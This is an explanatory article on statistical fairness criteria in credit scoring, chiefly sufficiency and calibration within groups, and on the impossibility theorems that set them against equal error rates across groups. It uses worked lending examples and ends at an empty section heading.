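# Sufficiency as a fairness criterion in credit scoring: calibration within groups and unequal error rates

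## Credit scores, cutoffs and three statistical tests of fairness

A credit score is a number that summarizes how likely a person is to repay borrowed money. Most national lenders in the United States were using statistical scoring by the 1970s, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), and they now use scores to help decide whom to solicit, whom to accept and what interest to charge. Researchers therefore ask whether scoring is fair to different groups of applicants, such as women and men, or Black and white applicants. One test, known as sufficiency, requires that applicants with the same score repay at the same rate regardless of group. Other tests compare the groups' acceptance rates, or the lender's error rates for each group. The same score can pass one test and fail another, and much of the dispute over fair lending algorithms is about which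 test should take priority.

### What a score predicts

A scoring company needs a definition of repayment that it can read off a credit file, usually the absence of a serious delinquency within a set period. According to Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, the FICO Risk Score shows how likely someone is to fall over 90 days behind on a debt within two years. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* describes a method that uses two snapshots of the same person's file, taken 24 months apart. FICO's analysts compute the predictive variables from the earlier snapshot and use the later one to classify the person as a good or bad payer. VantageScore (2022), a competitor, labels people "bad" if they let a debt become 90 days or more past due and "good" if they are never more than 30 days late, which leaves people in between with neither label.

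Under such definitions, a borrower who falls 100 days behind and then pays everything back counts as bad, while one who stops paying just after the period closes counts as good. Defaults also differ in how much of the debt the lender recovers, and the textbook chapter *Classification* says that any single yes-or-no measure of performance is typically an oversimplification. With that caveat, a creditworthy applicant (Y = 1) is one who would repay. In data, this means someone with no serious delinquency in the measured period.

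### From score to decision

The ideal score is the probability of repayment given everything the lender knows about the applicant, P(Y = 1 | X), where X stands for features such as income and credit history. To turn a score into a decision, the lender picks a cutoff and accepts applicants who score above it. Each application then has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the lender accepts it and whether the applicant would repay.

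| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | True positive: the lender earns interest | False positive: the lender loses money |
| Rejected | False negative: a creditworthy applicant goes without the loan | True negative: the lender avoids a loss |

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 800 of them would repay. The lender accepts 750 applicants, of whom 720 repay and 30 default. It rejects 80 of the 800 creditworthy applicants, so the false negative rate is 10 percent. It accepts 30 of the 200 applicants who would default, so the false positive rate is 15 percent. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of accepted applicants who repay, is 720 out of 750, or 96 percent. The false omission rate, the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid, is 80 out of 250, or 32 percent. The same 80 people are 10 percent of creditworthy applicants and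 32 percent of rejected ones, and much of the argument about fairness tests is about which of these groups to use as the denominator.

The cutoff depends on how much the lender loses on a bad loan and earns on a good one. For illustration, *Classification* assumes that a bad loan costs the lender six times what a good loan earns. A loan to someone with repayment probability p then breaks even when p = 6(1 − p), so p = 6/7, or about 86 percent. A lender with these costs turns down everyone whose chance of repaying is 80 percent, although four in five of them would have repaid. These false negatives would occur even if every probability were exactly right, so they do not show that the score is wrong.

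Lenders may also move the cutoff for reasons unrelated to the score. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, list risk appetite, product design, market conditions and supervisory requirements. They conclude that any fairness measure computed at a cutoff reflects both the model and a decision rule, so the same score can look more or less fair after the lender moves the cutoff.

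### Which outcome counts as positive

The table treats repayment as the positive outcome, and so does the text that follows. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) do the same in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, as does *The more the merrier* (2025). Many other credit-scoring papers treat default as the positive outcome, because it is the event a risk model is built to detect. This swaps false positives and false negatives. In *The effects of data preprocessing on probability of default model fairness* (2024), for example, a false positive is a predicted default that never happens, which is a false negative in the table above.

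*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) reports that a standard classifier had a false negative rate of 1.0 on a credit data set, meaning that it failed to flag any borrower who went on to default. A reader who missed the switch and assumed the repayment convention could conclude that the lender rejected every creditworthy applicant.

Swapping the positive outcome also changes what the predictive values measure. With default as the positive outcome, PPV is the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted, so "equal PPV" describes the applicants the lender turned away. The swap changes the meaning of a condition on a single error rate or predictive value, but not of one that covers both error rates or both predictive values.

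### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, note that machine-learning researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness and do not agree on which to prefer. Most belong to one of three families. In the formulas for these families, A is the applicant's group, R is the score, Y is the outcome, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

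Independence, R ⊥ A, requires scores to have the same distribution in every group. For decisions, it means equal acceptance rates, for example 75 percent of the applicants in each group. Its main weakness as a test of lending is that the condition does not include repayment. A lender could choose carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from another, and still accept the same share of both. The second group would then default more often and acquire a bad track record, a danger that *Classification* illustrates with a company's hiring. Kozodoi and colleagues add that when groups differ in their ability to repay, equal acceptance rates can leave the disadvantaged group with more defaults, and that a default may hurt a borrower more than a refusal would have.

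Separation, R ⊥ A | Y, requires that the score not depend on the group among people with the same actual outcome. For decisions, this means equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates across groups. For example, in each group the lender might reject 10 percent of those who would repay and accept 15 percent of those who would default. Computer scientists also call this equalized odds. Balance is a related condition for scores that compares only the groups' average scores. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, describe it as a test of whether people with the same later repayment received similar scores.

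Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | R, reverses the direction of the comparison. It starts from people with the same score and asks how many of them go on to repay:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b)

for every score r and every pair of groups a and b. Among applicants with a score of 700, say, 90 percent repay in each group. Once the lender knows the score, learning the applicant's group adds nothing to the forecast. Separation compares people who turned out alike, whereas sufficiency compares people who looked alike to the lender beforehand, and when repayment rates differ between groups an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both.

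### Calibration within groups

A score is calibrated within groups if its values are also correct as probabilities in each group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

If a score is calibrated within groups, then in every group, nine in ten applicants with a score of 0.9 repay. Sufficiency follows because the probability of repayment at a score of r is r, regardless of group.

The converse, that sufficiency implies calibration within groups, fails only because a score's values need not be probabilities. For example, a score with values 600, 700 and 800 is sufficient if 70, 90 and 98 percent of applicants with those respective scores repay in every group, but it is not calibrated, since 700 is not a probability. Replacing each value with its observed repayment rate (0.70, 0.90 and 0.98) produces a score that is calibrated within groups. *Classification* proves the general case in the same way, by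 relabelling each value r as ℓ(r) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a). Sufficiency guarantees that this probability is the same for every group, so one relabelling works for all of them. If two old values have the same repayment rate, they merge under one new label, and the score is still calibrated. For this reason authors often treat the two properties as interchangeable.

Calibration in the population as a whole is a weaker property than calibration within groups. Suppose that half of the applicants with a score of 0.8 come from group A, where 90 percent of them repay, and half from group B, where 70 percent do. Overall, 80 percent repay, which matches the score, but the score overstates the risk of lending to group A and understates the risk of lending to group B. Even when a score is calibrated within groups, it describes the repayment rate among all the people who share it and is not a fact about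 any one applicant.

### Three properties under one name

The word "sufficiency" can refer to the score, as in the condition just given, to the lender's accept-or-reject decision, or to acceptances alone. Sufficiency of the decision replaces R with the lender's yes or no. It requires that accepted applicants repay at the same rate in every group and that rejected applicants would have repaid at the same rate in every group. Predictive parity, in its common narrow sense, requires only equal PPV, meaning equal repayment rates among accepted applicants.

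A score can be perfectly calibrated within groups and still fail the tests applied to decisions. For example, two groups might each have 400 accepted applicants, each scored either 0.98 or 0.90.

| Score | Group A: accepted | Group A: repay | Group B: accepted | Group B: repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 300 | 294 | 100 | 98 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 300 | 270 |
| Total | 400 | 384 (96%) | 400 | 368 (92%) |

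Each score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups, and the lender uses one cutoff for everybody. PPV still differs by four percentage points because more of group A's accepted applicants score far above the cutoff. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, where an average over everyone above a cutoff depends on how far above it they are. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that estimates risk perfectly and lends to everyone whose default risk is under 10 percent. Default rates among its borrowers would still generally differ by group.

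PPV can also be equal when the score is not sufficient. Suppose group A's accepted applicants are split evenly between scores of 0.90 and 0.98 and repay at those rates, so 94 percent of them repay overall. If 94 percent of group B's accepted applicants repay at each score, the two groups have equal PPV, but a score of 0.98 overstates group B's repayment rate and a score of 0.90 understates it.

Benger and Ligett (2026) show in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that if a score satisfies independence or separation, decisions made with any single cutoff do too. The same is not true of sufficiency, because it holds among people with exactly the same score, and a cutoff groups together people with many different scores. Usage of "predictive parity" varies. Benger and Ligett use it for equality of both predictive values and note that other authors mean PPV alone. Atif and Giudici classify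 predictive parity under sufficiency. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) uses "positive predictive value parity", which is clumsier but hard to misread.

This ambiguity affects how to read the most detailed comparison of these criteria in credit scoring, by Kozodoi and colleagues. They measure sufficiency as the absolute difference in PPV between two groups at a cutoff. (They describe this in words as the chance that a member of the positive class is classified as positive, which is the true positive rate, but their formulas specify PPV.) Elsewhere in the paper, they treat calibration within groups as a way to implement sufficiency. But as the table shows, a lender could calibrate scores perfectly within each group and still have a PPV gap. The paper's experimental results on "sufficiency" are therefore about predictive parity.

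### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

All of these definitions assume that the lender knows who would have repaid. It finds this out only for the loans it makes, a problem statisticians call selective labels. In the table of four outcomes, the lender can fill in the top row but knows only the total of the bottom row. It can calculate acceptance rates, PPV and the calibration of scores above the cutoff. It has to estimate the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the false omission rate, because they all depend on rejected applicants. Predictive parity is therefore much easier to audit than separation, which may help explain its appeal but does not show that it is the fairer test.

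Repayment data can be missing for most applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembles 2012 records for LendingClub, an online lending platform. Of 390,644 applications, 53,367 became loans and 337,277 were rejected, so repayment is unknown for 86 percent.

Data on accepted applicants alone cannot show whether true positive rates differ between groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap measured in that sample is always zero. Nobody in the sample was rejected, so the false negative rate is zero in every group, however many creditworthy people the lender turned away.

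The alternative is to predict what the rejected applicants would have done, but errors in those predictions distort the fairness measure. In the earlier example, 80 of the 250 rejected applicants would have repaid. If a model predicts 130, the estimated false negative rate is 130 out of 850, or about 15 percent, instead of the true 10 percent. If the model is accurate for a second group with the same true rate, an audit would show a gap of five percentage points that does not exist. Prediction errors can also hide a real gap. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion in each group grows with the group's rejection rate multiplied by the average prediction error among its rejected members. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the groups that lenders reject most often, which are usually the groups whose treatment prompted the audit.

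There is also reason to expect such errors, because people who obtain credit differ from those who do not. FICO studied consumers whose files held collections or adverse public records but no earlier credit account. Only 18.8 percent of them had enough repayment history over the next 24 months for FICO to classify them. These consumers had probably satisfied a lender in some other way, such as by documenting a substantial income. FICO argues that a model built on them could greatly overstate the credit quality of the rest.

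Credit bureau records supply some of the missing outcomes. Bakker and colleagues, who link such records to census and tax data for over 25 million people, count someone as delinquent if they fall 90 or more days behind on any line of credit. A person whom one lender turned down may have a credit card or car loan from another, and the bureau file then contains an outcome that the first lender never saw. But that outcome is for different credit, perhaps for a smaller sum or at another interest rate, and the records still have no outcomes for people to whom nobody lends.

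## How equal predictive values coexist with unequal rejection of creditworthy applicants

An invented example can include the outcome for every applicant, even those the lender rejects. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants. Each applicant receives a score of either 0.9 or 0.5. The score is calibrated within both groups, so in each group 90% of applicants with a score of 0.9 would repay, as would 50% of those with a score of 0.5. The lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 6/7, as in the earlier illustration, so it accepts everyone at 0.9 and rejects everyone at 0.5. The groups differ only in how many applicants receive each score.

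| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (score 0.9) | 800 | 400 |
| Accepted and repay | 720 | 360 |
| Rejected (score 0.5) | 200 | 600 |
| Rejected, would have repaid | 100 | 300 |
| Repayment rate | 82% | 66% |
| PPV | 90% | 90% |
| False omission rate | 50% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 100/820 = 12.2% | 300/660 = 45.5% |
| False positive rate | 80/180 = 44.4% | 40/340 = 11.8% |

This lender satisfies sufficiency in all three senses. Its score is calibrated within groups, and both predictive values of its decisions are equal across groups, so PPV on its own is equal too. Yet it rejects 45.5 percent of the creditworthy applicants in group B and only 12.2 percent of those in group A. Its false positive rate is higher in A, where it accepts 44.4 percent of the applicants who would default, compared with 11.8 percent in B. Applicants in A are therefore more likely to get a loan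 whether or not they would repay it. Whether this is unfair to B is disputed.

The lender treats a person scored 0.5 the same way in either group. The false negative rates differ because B has three times as many people at that score. Half of them would repay, as in A, so B also has three times as many creditworthy people among its rejected applicants. B has fewer creditworthy applicants overall, 660 against 820, so its false negative rate is 3 × 820/660, or about 3.7, times A's.

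### Deriving the error rates

Let p be a group's repayment rate, μ the share of its applicants whom the lender accepts, and f the false omission rate, the share of rejected applicants who would repay. Every creditworthy applicant is either accepted or rejected, so

p = μ × PPV + (1 − μ) × f

Benger and Ligett rearrange this to find the acceptance rate:

μ = (p − f) / (PPV − f)

For group A this is (0.82 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.80, and for group B it is 0.16/0.40 = 0.40, as in the table. The rejected applicants who would repay are a share (1 − μ) × f of the whole group. Dividing by the creditworthy share, p, gives

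False negative rate = (1 − μ) × f / p

By the same reasoning, the false positive rate is μ × (1 − PPV)/(1 − p). Once PPV and f are fixed, μ and both error rates depend only on p. Two groups with the same predictive values and different repayment rates therefore have different error rates, however the lender built the score. Here is how the rates change with p when PPV is 90 percent and f is 50 percent.

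| Repayment rate | Acceptance rate | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 20% | 69.0% | 4.8% |
| 66% | 40% | 45.5% | 11.8% |
| 74% | 60% | 27.0% | 23.1% |
| 82% | 80% | 12.2% | 44.4% |

As the repayment rate rises, the false negative rate always falls and the false positive rate always rises. A difference in repayment can also produce much larger differences in these error rates. Each extra percentage point of repayment adds 1/(PPV − f), or 2.5, percentage points to the acceptance rate, so a gap of 16 points in repayment between A and B becomes a gap of 40 points in acceptance. A score that separated good risks from bad ones better would reduce this effect. If PPV were 95 percent and f were 20 percent in both groups, the false negative rates would be 4.2 percent in A and 11.7 percent in B. The gap would be much smaller, but B's creditworthy applicants would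 still be almost three times as likely to be rejected.

### Chouldechova's identity

The best-known example of this arithmetic comes from criminal justice. In 2016 ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, answered that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. When reoffense rates differ this much, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

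The proof is an identity that holds for any yes-or-no decision:

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

In lending terms, a share p × (1 − false negative rate) of all applicants are accepted and repay. PPV determines how many defaulters the lender accepts along with them, which at a PPV of 90 percent is one for every nine who repay. Dividing by 1 − p turns that number into a rate among all those who would default. For group A the identity gives 4.556 × 0.111 × 0.878 = 0.444, and for group B it gives 1.941 × 0.111 × 0.545 = 0.118, which match the first table. (Chouldechova's positive outcome is reoffending, but the algebra is the same for repayment.)

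If two groups have equal PPV and different repayment rates, the middle factor is the same for both but the first factor differs, so the false positive rate and the false negative rate cannot both be equal. One of them still can be, because the identity does not fix f. To give group B the same PPV and false negative rate as group A, the lender would need to find about 644 applicants in B who repay at 90 percent. With the score in the example, the lender can find only 400. Even if a better score let the lender find all 644, B's false positive rate would be about 19 percent, against A's 44 percent. When both predictive values are equal, as in the example, both error rates must differ.

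When groups have different repayment rates, equal PPV and equal error rates can coexist only if the decision has no false positives or, in a useless case, no true positives (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026, *The Pokémon Theorem*). This is slightly broader than the usual exception for perfect prediction. For example, a very cautious lender might accept half of the creditworthy applicants in each group and nobody who would default. Both groups would then have a PPV of 100 percent, a false negative rate of 50 percent and a false positive rate of zero. But 69 percent of A's rejected applicants would have repaid, against 49 percent of B's, so the decision would not satisfy sufficiency. Only a lender that makes no mistakes can equalize both predictive values and both error rates across these groups.

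### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result is about decisions, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar one about scores, with no cutoff, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups among people who would repay, and the same among people who would default. The last two are called balance. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal repayment rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

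The proof starts from the fact that a calibrated score must average out to the group's repayment rate. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would default. Then in each group

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

For group A this rearranges to y = 1 − 0.22x, and for group B to y = 1 − 0.52x. Balance requires one pair (x, y) that fits both equations. The two lines meet only at x = 0 and y = 1, where everyone who would default scores 0 and everyone who would repay scores 1. In the example, the averages are far from that point.

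| Average score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Applicants who would default | 0.68 | 0.55 |

If the repayment rates are equal, the two lines coincide and balance becomes possible, but not guaranteed. Kleinberg and colleagues show that it is possible by giving everyone the same score, which is calibrated and balanced but does not help the lender predict who will repay.

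Kleinberg and colleagues show that asking only for approximate fairness does not help much, since a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if repayment rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola derive an equation for how large the violation must be. For a calibrated score, a weighted average of the two balance gaps equals the difference in repayment rates multiplied by 1 − (y − x), where y and x are the average scores of one group's good and bad payers and the weights are the other group's repayment and default rates. In group A, y − x is only 0.17, so the average gap must be 0.16 × 0.83, or about 0.13. If y − x were 0.50, the average gap would be 0.08. The conflict is therefore milder for lenders whose scores are more informative or whose applicant groups repay at similar rates.

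Another option is to keep calibration and require balance only for people who would repay. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can work if the lender makes the score less informative for one group. For a random part of that group, the lender replaces each person's score with the group's repayment rate. The score remains calibrated, while the average score of creditworthy people in the group falls. Pleiss and colleagues call the method unsatisfactory because it withholds information about people at random. It also can't close the gap in the example. Even if the lender gave everyone in group A the same score of 0.82, A's creditworthy applicants would average 0.82 and B's would still average 0.72, so the lender would need better information about B to make the averages equal.

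Sufficiency also conflicts with independence, and perfect prediction does not resolve this conflict. A calibrated score averages 0.82 in group A and 0.66 in group B, so its distribution must differ between the groups. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no score satisfies both sufficiency and independence when repayment rates differ.

All these theorems take repayment rates as given, an assumption that may fail if people change their behavior in response to how an institution classifies them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule by weighing the cost of compliance against what they stand to gain from a favorable classification. Equal error rates and equal PPV can then hold together, because an institution can choose the classifier and the stakes so that both groups comply at the same rate. If compliance is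 systematically more costly for one group, the stakes must differ between the groups, which raises a fairness problem of its own. The model is consistent with Chouldechova's theorem, since it shows how the theorem's exception for equal rates can arise. Its relevance to lending depends on how far borrowers can choose whether to repay.

### A calibrated score with unequal PPV

PPV was equal in the two-group example because the score had only two values. Everyone the lender accepted had the same score, so calibration at that score and equal PPV were the same condition. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score with two values always satisfies predictive parity. A calibrated score with more values may not, as in the earlier example with scores of 0.98 and 0.90.

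To see what happens to the error rates in such a case, suppose a new version of the score gives some accepted applicants 0.95 and the rest 0.75. The rejected applicants remain at 0.5, in the same numbers as before, and the cutoff is now 0.7.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 150 | 300 | 225 |
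| Accepted in total | 800 | 720 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| 0.50 (rejected) | 200 | 100 | 600 | 300 |

The score is still calibrated within groups, and the lender uses one cutoff for everyone, but PPV is now 90 percent in A and 80 percent in B. B's false negative rate is now 300/620, or 48.4 percent, while A's is still 12.2 percent. An auditor who looked only at PPV would conclude that the lender had been too lenient toward B, since B's borrowers default twice as often, while one who looked only at false negatives would conclude that it had been too strict. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) cites this problem, called inframarginality, as a reason for caution with common error measures in general, because it is hard to tell from them alone whether a lender has discriminated.

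The effect is large in real data. Benger and Ligett took summary statistics on United States credit scores and applied the rule that makes the fewest mistakes overall. Among those it accepted, 91 percent of white people and 79 percent of Black people repaid. Among those it rejected, 20 percent of white people and 13 percent of Black people would have repaid. To make both predictive values equal across groups, they had to adjust the decisions separately for each group and use some randomization for white applicants, because no cutoff alone could produce the required decisions. The adjusted rule had a PPV of 91 percent and a false omission rate of 23 percent in both groups, and accuracy fell from 88.2 to 86.8 percent.

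### Combining a calibrated score with equal error rates

The impossibility theorems do not in general rule out combining a calibrated score with equal error rates in lending decisions, although they are often read as proof that a lender must choose between them. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that each theorem applies two conditions to a single output, either the score or the decision. A lender produces both, so it can require calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decision.

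The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* illustrates the distinction with two groups of 50 people each. In lending terms, 40 people in the first group and 10 in the second would repay. Suppose the lender accepts all of these creditworthy people, along with 2 of the 10 who would default in the first group and 8 of the 40 in the second. The false negative rate is then zero and the false positive rate 20 percent in both groups. Now suppose each accepted person's score is their group's PPV, 40/42 or 10/18, and each rejected person's score is zero. This score is calibrated within groups, and the lender can reach the same decisions with a single cutoff of 0.5. Balance fails, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies, because the average score of creditworthy people, which here equals their group's PPV, is 0.95 in the first group and 0.56 in the second.

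More commonly, a lender that wants equal error rates has to apply a different cutoff to each group. In the original example, where the scores are 0.9 and 0.5, so many applicants share each score that the lender also needs a lottery among them. It could accept about 75 percent of group A's applicants at 0.9 and none at 0.5, and accept all of group B's applicants at 0.9 and about 24 percent at 0.5.

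| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 598 | 546 |
| False negative rate | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| False positive rate | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| PPV | 90% | 79% |

The score has not changed and is still calibrated within groups, but the lender has given up predictive parity and no longer treats people with the same score alike. Group A's false negative rate has risen from 12.2 percent, and group B's has fallen from 45.5 percent.

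With a finely graded score, a lender can equalize one of the error rates by setting a separate cutoff for each group. As the lender lowers a group's cutoff, it accepts more of the creditworthy applicants and also more of those who would default. A group's ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff. Cutoffs alone can equalize both error rates only where the two groups' curves meet. *Classification* explains that the lender can reach any other combination of rates that lies under both curves by using some randomization.

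Reich and Vijaykumar ask when a lender could equalize error rates by changing the score while keeping one cutoff for everybody. They find that accepted applicants in each group must repay at a rate no lower than the cutoff, and rejected applicants at a rate below it. The decisions in the last table meet this condition at a cutoff of 0.75, which suits a lender that loses three times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. Accepted applicants repay at 90 percent in A and 79 percent in B, and rejected applicants would repay at 70 and 50 percent. Using these four rates as the new scores gives a calibrated score that produces equal error rates at a single cutoff. The lottery remains, but it now determines scores, and about a quarter of A's applicants who used to have a 0.9 receive a 0.70 instead.

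Not every lender can use this solution. For any decision, the odds that an accepted applicant repays equal the group's overall odds of repayment multiplied by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. With the information in the example, that ratio cannot exceed 1.98 in group A. Equal error rates would impose the same ceiling on group B, limiting its PPV to 79 percent. A lender that breaks even when 6/7 of its loans, or 86 percent, are repaid would lose money on B's loans overall, and no calibrated score built from this information could lead it to equal error rates unless it rejected everyone. More informative applicant data would raise the ceiling, and Reich and Vijaykumar show that it can only widen the range of cutoffs at which calibration and equal error rates are compatible.

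## The case for judging a score by whether it means the same in every group

To equalize error rates in the two-group example, the lender had to reject about 200 people in group A who each had a 90 percent chance of repaying, and lend to about 150 people in group B who each had a 50 percent chance. Many defenders of sufficiency object to both steps. They think a lender should judge applicants by how likely they are to repay and hold everyone to one standard, using a score that indicates the same risk in every group.

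### Equal treatment at equal risk

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel set out this position in the 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. The lender estimates each applicant's risk as accurately as it can, then decides how much risk it will accept and lends to everyone below that level, so that "similarly risky individuals are treated similarly, regardless of group membership". No applicant would be rejected while a riskier applicant from another group got a loan.

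They also argue that this policy is better for borrowers. People who default pay fees and penalties and find it harder to borrow later. If a foreclosure lowers the value of nearby homes, the loss falls mostly on the borrower's own community. When costs and benefits are about the same for everyone, the cutoff that is best for society as a whole is also best for each community. A more lenient cutoff for one group would give some of its members loans that leave them worse off on average. In the two-group example, about half of the extra borrowers in group B would default.

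This argument supports a common cutoff, but not necessarily the one a lender would choose. An applicant with an 80 percent chance of repaying gains from a loan on average if defaulting would harm them less than four times as much as a repaid loan would benefit them. The lender in the two-group example would still refuse this applicant because it breaks even at 86 percent. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a bank's best cutoff may differ from society's, and that different cutoffs for different groups may sometimes be justified, for example if they would improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

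### When a score means different things

A lender that treats equal scores alike treats equal risks alike only if a score indicates the same risk in each group. In the earlier case, 90 percent of group A's applicants with a score of 0.8 repay, but only 70 percent of group B's do. If the lender knew this, it could profit by accepting A's applicants and rejecting B's at that score. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) describes this as an incentive for statistical discrimination, which means using group membership as evidence about an individual.

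The incentive exists only if the lender can observe the applicant's group. If it cannot, a miscalibrated score still leads to decisions that are less justified for one group than the other. In the example, a lender that treated the score as accurate would reject everyone at 0.8, including people in group A it could have lent to profitably.

The COMPAS tool shows that the incentive is real. Its scores ignore gender, and the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that in Broward County about 55 percent of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65 percent of men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. Anecdotal reports describe judges mentally discounting women's scores, and Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men.

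### Why a single standard produces unequal error rates

Even if a lender estimates every risk correctly and uses one cutoff, its error rates will usually differ by group. Let r be an applicant's true probability of repaying. In a large group, the lender's false negative rate is then

False negative rate = (sum of r over rejected applicants) / (sum of r over all applicants)

Both sums depend on how many people in the group have each value of r, and neither shows whether the lender treats two people with the same r alike. To find that out, an auditor would have to check whether the riskiest people the lender accepts, those at the margin close to the cutoff, are equally risky in each group. Error rates also count people far from the cutoff, so they have the same inframarginality problem as PPV. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that differences in error rates reflect how risk is distributed more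 than the quality of the decisions.

A group's error rate can fall without the lender treating anyone better. In the two-group example, suppose 200 more people from group B apply, all with scores of 0.9. The lender accepts them all, and B's false negative rate falls from 45.5 to 35.7 percent, although the lender still turns away the same 300 creditworthy people.

The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* illustrates the argument with diabetes screening. About 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of white Americans have the disease. If doctors screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5 percent, they screen 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, they screen 79 percent of Asian Americans and 67 percent of white Americans. To screen 75 percent of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2 percent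 for Asian patients and lower it to 1 percent for white patients. Some Asian patients at relatively high risk would then miss a useful test, and some low-risk white patients would have one they did not need.

The same paper includes a proof that this conflict arises for almost every set of group risk distributions. In those cases, the policy that does the most good overall has acceptance rates and false positive rates that differ between groups. "Almost every" is used in the technical sense that exceptions exist, but the probability of drawing one at random is zero.

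The comparison with lending is imperfect because a doctor who advises a low-risk patient against a test is acting in the patient's interest, while a lender that rejects an applicant is protecting its own money. A creditworthy applicant who is rejected may therefore have a complaint that the patient does not. The theorem shows that equal error rates conflict with the best single cutoff, but whether lenders should give up that cutoff to equalize them is a separate moral question.

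### People, coins and rooms

In these examples, the groups have different rates of repayment or disease. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a fair algorithm can fail most statistical tests of fairness even when the rates are equal. He asks whether any of these tests is necessary for fairness, meaning that an algorithm that fails it must be unfair to people because of their group. A single fair algorithm that fails a test is enough to show that the test is not necessary.

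Hedden imagines that everyone in a population randomly receives a biased coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random to room A or room B. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to predict as well, and the algorithm does not use the room.

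Suppose Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. The coins with each label land heads in exactly that proportion, and heads is the positive outcome, like repayment.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads | 50% | 50% |
| Algorithm predicts heads | 60% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
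| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| False omission rate | 12.5% | 40% |
| Average score of those who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of those who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The algorithm fails ten of the eleven tests that Hedden considers, including independence, separation, balance and predictive parity. It passes only calibration within groups, which it could not fail because each score is the coin's true chance. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50-50 and so harder to predict. Hedden concludes, "The algorithm is perfectly fair; it is the statistical criteria that must go".

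Hedden says the argument does not depend on coins. Suppose an algorithm gives each borrower's true probability of default, and someone then assigns the borrowers to rooms at random. The algorithm can still fail the same ten tests. Past injustice may have made borrowers risky, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

Hedden concedes that the example is unrealistic. Rooms have no history of oppression and do not influence which coin a person gets, whereas race and gender affect people's circumstances. Real groups with equal repayment rates would also probably have more similar distributions of risk than the two rooms. Hedden accepts, too, that failing one of the ten tests can be evidence of unfairness, so an auditor who found a large gap in false negative rates could agree with Hedden and still have a reason to investigate.

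The argument is about predictions, not what a lender should do with them. If a fair score leads to bad outcomes for a disadvantaged group, Hedden suggests changing something other than the score, such as the tax system or the cutoffs used for different groups. One can therefore consistently accept the coin argument and reject a single cutoff.

### Hinsch's single test of procedural fairness

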